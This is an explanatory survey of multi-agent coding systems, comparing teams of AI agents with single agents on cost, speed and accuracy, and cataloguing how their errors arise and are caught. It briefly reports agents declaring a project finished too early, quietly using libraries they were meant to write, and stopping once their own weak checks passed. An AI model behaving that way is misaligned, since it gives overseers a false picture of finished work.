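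To measure the effect of the separate worktrees, the researchers also ran the system with all the engineers working in one folder, under instructions to stay out of each other's files. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the missing code of Python libraries. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce a research paper, and another model grades the code.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
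|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Several engineers in one folder | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Several engineers in separate worktrees | 59.1% | 63.3% |

Sharing a folder did more harm on PaperBench, where the manager had no existing file structure to guide its assignments. Agents in CooperBench had separate copies of the code too and still did much worse than a single agent, so isolation alone is not enough. In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager also divides the work, and later work starts from code that has already been merged and tested.

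On Commit0-Lite, the team of four engineers cost more than four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long. Four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse. Results also depended on which files the manager assigned. In two runs on the same library, the pass rate was 34.3% when the manager assigned a file that much of the other code depended on, and 8.7% when it left that file unassigned.

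### A C compiler built by 16 agents

Two companies have tried parallel agents on far larger jobs. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by its researcher Nicholas Carlini. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch in Rust, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

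The system had no lead agent, and the agents could not message each other. Each had its own container and its own clone of a shared repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a lock file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to the `current_tasks` folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its clone, pushed the result and deleted its lock file. The harness then started a fresh session. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

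This worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

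Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added a system that ran the tests automatically and enforced stricter rules on new commits, but the problem never fully went away.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The compiler still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation turned off. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini did not try the same job with only one agent, so the project shows that 16 agents could do it but not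 how much the extra 15 helped.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, set its agents to build a web browser. Wilson Lin described the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and gave a fuller history of its failed designs in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*.

In the first team design, all the agents were equals. They recorded their work in one shared file, and an agent had to lock that file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Waiting for the lock reduced the output of twenty agents to about what one to three could have produced without waiting. Carlini's locks probably worked better because each covered a single task, so other agents could still claim different tasks.

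Cursor then removed the lock and instead rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

The next design had a planner, an executor that assigned work to workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue. This fixed many of the problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then merged the planner's job into the executor's, which gave the executor too much to do. The executor stopped at random, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early.

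In the final design, planners don't write code. They create tasks and can start more planners for parts of the project. Workers don't communicate with one another. Each works in its own copy of the repository and sends the planner a single report on what it did, any departures from the plan, and any concerns.

Cursor also tried using a separate agent to check and merge all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. If each worker finishes a patch every *T* minutes and each merge takes *m* minutes, one merging agent can serve at most *T/m* workers. With 30-minute tasks and two-minute merges, that is 15 workers. This limit explains how a lead agent could help pairs in CooperBench while a similar role slowed down Cursor's team.

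Requiring every commit to be error-free also brought the system to a halt, since many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor let the agents commit code with some errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, and suggests a final repair pass before any release.

The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. An engineer on the project told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine. They wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin doesn't give a dollar cost but says Cursor's long-running experiments used trillions of tokens. The code was almost entirely runnable, but Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws. The agents had also used some existing libraries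 for parts they were supposed to write themselves. Lin blames this on instructions that didn't forbid it.

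## When a team of agents does better than one

Several experiments from 2026 compare a team of agents with a single agent, which Anthropic and Cursor did not do for their compiler and browser teams. In most of the experiments on code, the team scored a few points higher and cost several times as much.

### Two companies' advice

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) makes the case for teams of agents. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans a search and starts subagents that explore different parts of the question at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window, so the team can cover more text than one agent could hold. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies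 in the S&P 500. The team split up the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to teams using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. The company recommended teams only where the result is worth the extra tokens, and cautioned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. In *Anthropic*, a note on the post, Willison (2025) called the 200,000-token context limit the key reason to use subagents. Models with larger context windows have since weakened that reason.

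Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He explained his reasoning in a session written up as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a lead agent has to build a clone of the game Flappy Bird, and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first may produce scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second a bird that looks like it came from a different game. This can happen even when both follow their instructions, because each works without information about the other's design choices.

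More generally, Yan argued that actions carry unstated decisions, such as which style or library to use, and that these decisions conflict unless every agent knows about them. He therefore wanted agents to share their full histories instead of short messages. Even that is not enough for agents working in parallel, because they can't see decisions the others are making at that moment, so Yan preferred one agent, or several taking turns. Since a shared history eventually outgrows the context window, Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

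The two positions were closer than they looked. Yan accepted subagents that only read code and report back, which is roughly what Anthropic's research subagents do with web pages. Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for work with many dependencies between them.

Cognition has since changed its view, and in April 2026 it announced that it had built a few multi-agent features into Devin. It explained on its blog that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. For example, a separate agent reviews Devin's patches. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, this reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. These figures cover Cognition's own product and include no comparison with a single agent. Cognition also lets Devin split a large task among several "managed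 Devins" that work in parallel on separate machines. This fits the rule that only one agent writes only if each Devin has its own part of the code.

### Matching cost and time

If a team spends four times as much as a single agent and scores higher, the extra money may explain the result. The single agent could have used that money to work longer, reason more or make several attempts. Let S₁(c) be the score that one agent has reached after spending *c*, and Sₜ(c) the team's score after spending the same amount. Most reports compare final scores, which gives

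Sₜ(Cₜ) − S₁(C₁)

where the team's total cost Cₜ is usually several times the single agent's total cost C₁. A comparison at equal cost is

Sₜ(c) − S₁(c)

for the same *c*. Replacing *c* with minutes gives a comparison at equal time. The two can point in opposite directions, because parallel agents spend money faster. A team may be ahead after ten minutes and behind after ten dollars. The first comparison matters to someone with a deadline, and the second to a company that runs thousands of bug fixes a day.

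Giving a team and a single agent the same budget can also make the comparison unfair. A team has to divide the budget among its members, so each may run out before finishing its part. A single agent stops when it judges the job done, and the rest of its budget goes unused unless the harness prompts it to continue.

### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, held prompts, tools and the total number of steps constant. Each member of a team therefore got fewer steps than an agent working alone. They compared a single agent with four topologies:

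- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralized:* a lead agent assigns work, checks the results and combines them.
- *Decentralized:* the agents discuss the problem in rounds until they agree.
- *Hybrid:* a lead agent directs the work, and the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

There are 260 configurations in total. Nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks make 180, and eight models on two more benchmarks add 80. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with two of the arrangements.

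| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

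The 80.8% gain is relative, from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings, which didn't depend on one another.

PlanCraft's tasks can't be divided this way. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents took up steps that the third could have used.

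On SWE-bench Verified, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent. The hybrid team came closest, scoring 2.1% lower in relative terms. That difference is about one percentage point, or roughly two attempts out of 160, so it could easily be chance. The independent team's loss was larger, but its aggregator didn't choose one of the answers, so its result has little bearing on systems like Agentless, which generate many patches and use tests to choose one.

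### Coordination overhead and error amplification

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns that a team takes, relative to a single agent:

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

A turn is one step of reasoning and response. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralized team 27.7, which gives

O = (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 × 100% ≈ 285%

Overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized ones and 515% for hybrid ones. On average, the centralized team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent and succeeded about as often (46.3% versus 46.6%).

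These figures don't fit perfectly with the claim that budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report that every system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but also that centralized teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents. That is hard to explain if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded equally often.

Error amplification compares failure rates. If P is the share of tasks solved, then

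A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

On SWE-bench Verified, the independent team's failure rate divided by the single agent's is (1 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.522), or about 1.16, so the team failed about 16% more often. On financial analysis, the ratio for the centralized team is 0.57, so it failed about 43% less often than a single agent.

The paper has a second measure with almost the same name, trace-level error amplification, which uses the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. These numbers are much larger than those for the first measure, but they don't mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes in its final answers. Oddly, the figure is highest for independent teams, whose agents never communicate. By itself, the measure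 had no significant relationship with success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures. But the better a single agent did, the more strongly a high value was associated with lower success for the team.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. The part about the number of agents depends on how well one agent does alone. In simplified form, the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

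0.040 − 0.236z

where *z* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero at z = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below this threshold the formula predicts that more agents help, and above it that they hurt. The likely reason is that a team adds costs and new kinds of mistakes on every task, but can only gain on tasks that a single agent would fail.

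The rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This was not a completely independent test, because the final regression used data from those same two benchmarks. The rule also has exceptions. Single agents averaged 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, yet centralized teams did 19.2% worse. On WorkBench, single agents scored well above the threshold, yet decentralized teams did 5.6% better.

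The 45% threshold is statistically uncertain. The 0.040 is not significantly different from zero, so the true crossing point could be noticeably above or below 45%. All 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After correcting for this, the researchers could no longer confirm the term that produces the threshold. The best-supported remaining term shows that scores are higher where a single agent does well, which would be true even if teams made no difference. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

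The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers held back while fitting it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full regression was better at ranking, picking the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-back cases.

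For programmers, the main limits are the age of the models and the small number of coding tasks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from Terminal-Bench, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The runs were also short, so we can learn little from them about programs that take hours to write.

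### Subagents at equal cost

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) used newer models and much longer tasks. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench. OpenAI's Codex worked on each task as a single agent, and again with an added sentence that let the lead agent delegate. The lead agent always did so, starting a median of seven to ten subagents. The researchers saved the code every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each version, so they could compare scores at any time or cost.

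| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents improved the score in every comparison, by 1.2 to 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These gains are small compared with chance variation, since two identical runs on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the largest gain came from one program, hush, on which the single agent passed 13.0% of the tests and the team passed 87.7%. The median gain for the model with the largest gain was 1.5 points.

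The team did not beat the single agent at equal cost. After each had spent $3 on NL2Repo-Bench, the single agent passed 67.1% of the tests and the team passed 31.5%. The team pulled ahead only after spending about four times what a single agent spends on average, and by then the single agent had usually stopped. The team gained a few points with the extra money, but this comparison doesn't show how the single agent would have done with the same amount.

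Whether the team outperformed the single agent in equal time depended on how the benchmark tested the code. NL2Repo-Bench tests each module separately, so modules from several subagents start passing early. After five minutes, the team scored 47.2% and the single agent 16.9%. ProgramBench runs the whole program, which fails every test until an agent has connected the parts. The lead agents wrote the connecting file later than the single agents did, and the teams had no early advantage.

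When the subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent on both benchmarks and cost more, even though Luna's price is about a twentieth of Sol's.

### Why subagents help on hard programs

The gain was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks. On 16 of them, subagents raised the share of tests passed by an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer models need subagents less, but the median gains on these tasks did not fall steadily. They were 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points. On the ten of these tasks that were in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4, so it is too early to say that the benefit is disappearing.

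The researchers examined what subagents contribute and whether a single agent could get the same benefit more cheaply. One candidate is self-checking. In all 17 single-agent runs they read closely, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. The agent rebuilding the database tool skeema, for instance, never tested its program with a database.

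They then added one instruction to the single agent's prompt: try every command, option and input format of the original program before writing any code, record the exact outputs, and check its own program against them before finishing. On atlas, another database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone, 75% alone with the instruction and 77% with subagents. Across the hard tasks, the instruction added an average of 6.7 points and raised costs by 50%, while subagents added 8.8 points and raised costs by 275%.

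The instruction is an easy improvement where it works, but a few tasks account for much of the gain. The median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 from subagents. The instruction made little difference with the two newer models, and none with GPT-5.6 Sol in another harness. It also requires a working program to copy, which most projects don't have.

The amount of checking can't explain everything either, and it probably matters less than what the agents check. The researchers counted how often each system ran the original and the new program on the same input. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median was only slightly higher for teams (17) than for single agents (15.3), yet teams gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the medians were 56 for teams and 19 for single agents, but the gain was only 2.8 points.

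Teams may also benefit from fresh context, since every subagent starts with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress had slowed. Then one agent resumed its old conversation, while another continued from the same code but started a new conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions improved the code faster during the first hour in all six comparisons, but the resumed session eventually caught up in five of them.

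The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol working on delta, a program for viewing the differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later was still passing only the same tests. The fresh agents read the manual, tried a wide range of options and fixed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Starting a new session with subagents brought even faster gains, but not larger ones for the same money.

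The last possible explanation for the team's lead is modular code. A lead agent that splits up a program has to divide it into files, which a single agent may never do. On delta, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone wrote 7,728 lines in a single file, while the team wrote 22 files. Delta was also the only one of the three programs on which the team ended clearly ahead at equal cost with both models tested. Fresh sessions didn't close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes modularity a plausible explanation. The team's instructions also told it to split the work by module, but a single agent given the same instructions recovered at most a quarter of the lead. Nobody tested modularity by itself, and three programs are too few to establish that it explains the lead.

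Teams also broke working code more often. On solar, a compiler, the lead agent added code that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 checks, but all of them used one-line programs, so they missed the error. In a separate trial on the Lua interpreter, the lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The team failed 76 tests that a single agent passed, and 69 of those tests needed a connection between the core and the libraries, which no agent had been told to write.

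A small replication in Claude Code gave similar results. With Claude Opus 5.5 on ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo-Bench tasks, the team did no better than the single agent. With longer runs, the Claude Code team beat the single agent on solar, where the Codex team had lost.

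### A team or more reasoning

Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate to think through a problem. Raising it costs more, as does adding agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares the two on 50 web applications, each built from a written specification. Other agents test each finished application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Two models each built the applications alone and as a team with up to five subagents at once, at medium and maximum effort.

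| Model and effort | Arrangement | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | One agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | One agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | One agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
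| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | One agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, a gain of 7.3 points for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort (p = 0.005). It would still be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other three results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.4.

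For someone using GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, a team costs an extra $1.85 per application, or about 25 cents for each point gained. Switching to maximum effort costs an extra $3.60, or about 32 cents a point, but gains 11.4 points in total. The two are similar value for money, but the team is the better choice when time is short because maximum effort takes three times as long.

The table also shows a third option, which is to use a different model. A single Claude Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than any arrangement of GPT-6 Sol and cost less than Sol working alone at maximum effort. Opus itself did not improve significantly with either more effort or a team. Its maximum-effort team cost $122 per application and scored only 1.7 points higher than the single medium-effort agent, which cost $4.08.

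Most of the extra cost came from resending each subagent's history and its copy of the specification. In a typical maximum-effort run, the Opus subagents read 224 million cached tokens, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

As lead agents, GPT-6 Sol split the application among parallel subagents within minutes, while Opus usually first wrote down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Opus's approach addresses Yan's worry about conflicting decisions, but it also explains why the Opus teams were slower than one agent. Vals AI ran each arrangement only once and told both leads to delegate, so the results don't show what a lead agent would gain by delegating only when it saw a reason to.

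### How many agents

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied team size from 1 to 32 agents. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers can slow a project down. The teams built eight web applications with a Kimi K2 model and fixed roles like those in MetaGPT. Token use *per agent* was lowest at about eight agents for nearly all the applications.

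That number does not establish the best team size. Total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents, including from four to eight. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also leaves out the quality of the application and the time taken.

Dividing by the number of agents can produce such a minimum by itself. Suppose a project needs F tokens of planning regardless of team size, each agent uses *a* tokens for its own work, and communication adds *bn²* tokens for *n* agents. Then

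tokens per agent = F/n + a + bn

which is lowest at n = √(F/b). With F = 640,000, a = 50,000 and b = 10,000, the minimum is at eight agents. Four agents would use 1 million tokens in total, or 250,000 each. Eight would use 1.68 million, or 210,000 each, and look more efficient while costing 68% more. If the planning became four times as wasteful, the "optimal" team would grow to 16.

Studies that measure success don't agree on the best team size. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, out of a maximum of nine, while decentralized teams with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Geng and Neubig's coding team did best with four engineers.

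### Where the studies agree and differ

Researchers agree most clearly that a team's performance depends on how the task is structured. Teams did best when agents could work on separate parts and a lead agent could combine the results, as in financial analysis and web research, and worst when each step depended on the one before. Small bug fixes also involved little work that could be divided among agents, both in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in Li and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and Kimi Code.

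Across the studies, a team also helps more when a single agent leaves a lot undone. GPT-6 Sol gained from a team when it scored 77.6% alone, but not significantly when it scored 89.0%. This doesn't confirm the 45% threshold, since 77.6% is far above it. The threshold refers to the share of tasks solved, while Vals AI and Lyu et al. measure the share of tests passed, and a program can pass most of its tests without being finished.

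Weak subagents seem to be a poor way to save money when writing code. The Luna subagents failed, and Kim and colleagues found in a web research test that strong subagents mattered more than a strong lead agent. Anthropic's team of research agents did well with Sonnet subagents under an Opus lead, but those subagents only had to find information, and the single agent in that comparison did not have the same budget.

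The evidence is mixed on whether teams finish sooner than a single agent. They did with GPT-6 Sol on web applications and with GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo-Bench, but they took longer with Opus 5.5 on web applications and in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons. How the lead agent organises the work probably explains part of the difference, since a team that works in waves loses much of the benefit of working in parallel.

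Results also differ on whether teams help more with hard or easy tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested the subagents built into Codex and saw the largest gains on hard ProgramBench tasks. They cite a study by Samway and colleagues, who ran a team of their own design on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and saw the largest gains on easy ones. Either the team's design or the choice of tasks could account for the difference.

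## How errors pass through a pipeline and how they are caught

A long task gives an agent, or a team, many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and a check after every step finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors. A step ends well if it was right to begin with or if the check repaired it, so the whole task succeeds with probability

(p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ

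If each step succeeds 98% of the time (p = 0.98) and a task has 50 steps (n = 50), the chance that the whole task succeeds without checks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If checks catch and fix 80% of errors (c = 0.8), each step succeeds 99.6% of the time and the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. Reaching 82% without checks would require a model that makes only a fifth as many mistakes.

### What the formula leaves out

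The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that any unrepaired error ruins the task, and that checks never damage correct work. Real pipelines violate all three assumptions, though this does not always make them less reliable.

Many errors do no lasting harm. In the StateMirror data, 32.3% of SWE-agent's successful runs contained a false assumption about the repository or the tools. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed debates among agents that mostly ran on small open models. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but agents failed to recover from an error in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. This gap partly follows from the definitions, since a group that corrects its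 mistakes usually ends up with the right answer. The comparison also left out coding tasks. Still, it suggests that *c* matters at least as much as *p*.

Errors also cluster. A model that misunderstands a tool's format repeats the mistake, and an engineer agent that receives a wrong requirement may build it into every file. As a result, more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts, but one wrong assumption can cause dozens of errors in a single run, and a check based on the same assumption misses all of them.

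Checks can do damage too. If a check spoils a share *f* of the correct steps, the chance of success becomes

(p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.01, the 82% success rate falls to 50%. Once *f* passes about 0.016, the task is more likely to succeed without the check. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so even rare false alarms can undo the benefit of a check that finds most errors.

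### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 modes, in a taxonomy called MAST. The latest version covers 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
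| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), resetting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The shares in the table therefore depend mostly on a model's judgement. Agreement also shows only that people apply the labels consistently, not that the labels identify causes. An agent may repeat a step because its harness is badly designed or because its model is weak, but MAST classifies the repetition as a system design failure in both cases.

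Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer role prompts raised its success rate on a set of small programs from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new structure sent work back until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviewers' points were resolved. This raised the rate to 40.6%, though most of the programs still failed. The percentages fit a set of 32 programs, which would mean that the number of successes rose from 8 to 13, and the gain may be partly due to luck.

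### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how a team is organised. The ChatDev repairs partly support this, since changing the organisation helped while the model stayed the same, but they don't show how a better model would have performed with the old organisation.

Later evidence suggests that better models remove a good part of the problem. In January 2026, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to newer models on an investigation task that did not involve coding. It counted 86 cases of repeated steps with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini-3-Flash. Incorrect verification improved less, appearing in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs and 66% of Gemini's. It also distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode, appearing in only 14% of Gemini's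 successful runs. Repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, appeared in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, so they may often be harmless.

How agents are organised still determines which failures can happen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that work for different people, found no counterpart to three MAST modes when each agent holds its own context: lost history, reset conversations and repeated steps. Together, these modes make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. The absence of repeated steps is surprising, because single agents with their own histories repeat steps too.

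The conjecture is strongest where an agent lacks information. In ParallACT's contradictory instances, parallel agents running the same model succeeded far more often when each received both requests. A smarter model would not help an agent account for a request it never receives. The conjecture is much weaker for failures such as disobeying the task or stopping too early, which a better model can avoid without any change to the team.

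### What each kind of check misses

Programmers and harnesses can check code in several ways, and each has a characteristic gap.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Invalid code | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| The agent's own tests | Slips in cases the agent thought of | Misunderstandings that the tests share with the code |
| Given tests | Departures from the behaviour the tests cover | Everything outside them |
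| A reference program | Any difference in output on the inputs tried | Untried inputs, and faults in the reference |
| A second model | Mistakes that show in the code or the request | Mistakes it would have made itself |
| A person | Conflicts with what the user wanted but didn't write down | Subtle faults in a large patch |

Compiling is fast and almost never rejects correct code, but it catches few errors in how a program behaves. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed ChatDev's superficial checks but broke the rules of chess.

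An agent's own tests can miss errors in a less obvious way, by repeating the misunderstanding that caused them. In the date library, an agent that believes the extra day of a leap year counts from February will write `month >= 2`, then write a test that expects the resulting wrong day, so the test passes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which model-written tests concentrated on the kinds of errors models make and neglected the more varied errors people make. An agent's tests can also be too easy, like the 27 one-line programs that failed to expose the bug in the solar compiler.

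Tests supplied with a task come from someone other than the agent, so they are less likely to reflect the agent's misunderstanding. But they cover only part of what the user wants, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many tests that rejected correct solutions. In a pipeline, such a test has the same effect as *f* in the formula, because it can lead an agent to change correct code.

Comparing a program's output with that of a reference program can catch errors that nobody thought to write a test for. Carlini's agents used GCC this way to locate faults in their compiler. The method requires an existing program that does the same job, which rules it out for most new features. It also treats every bug in the reference program as correct behaviour, and it finds only the errors that the chosen inputs trigger.

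People can notice that a patch solves the wrong problem, but they also miss things. The engineers who vetted SWE-bench Verified approved at least 82 problems in which OpenAI later found serious faults.

### Models as reviewers

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author has the same training. If the model wrongly treats a function as returning a list, it will write code that expects a list and probably approve that code on review. A fresh conversation removes the author's arguments from the reviewer's context but does not correct the model's error.

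Suppose two checks each repair 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they repair 96% of errors, and the 50-step task succeeds 96% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and success stays at 82%. Two instances of one model fall somewhere between these extremes, but there is little evidence on where. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that reviewers from the same model family as the author repeat its errors, but acknowledges that none of the experiments it reviews measured this directly in a simple author-then-reviewer sequence. Pitre and colleagues found that debating teams of mixed models had fewer recovery failures than teams built on one model, but more communication failures.

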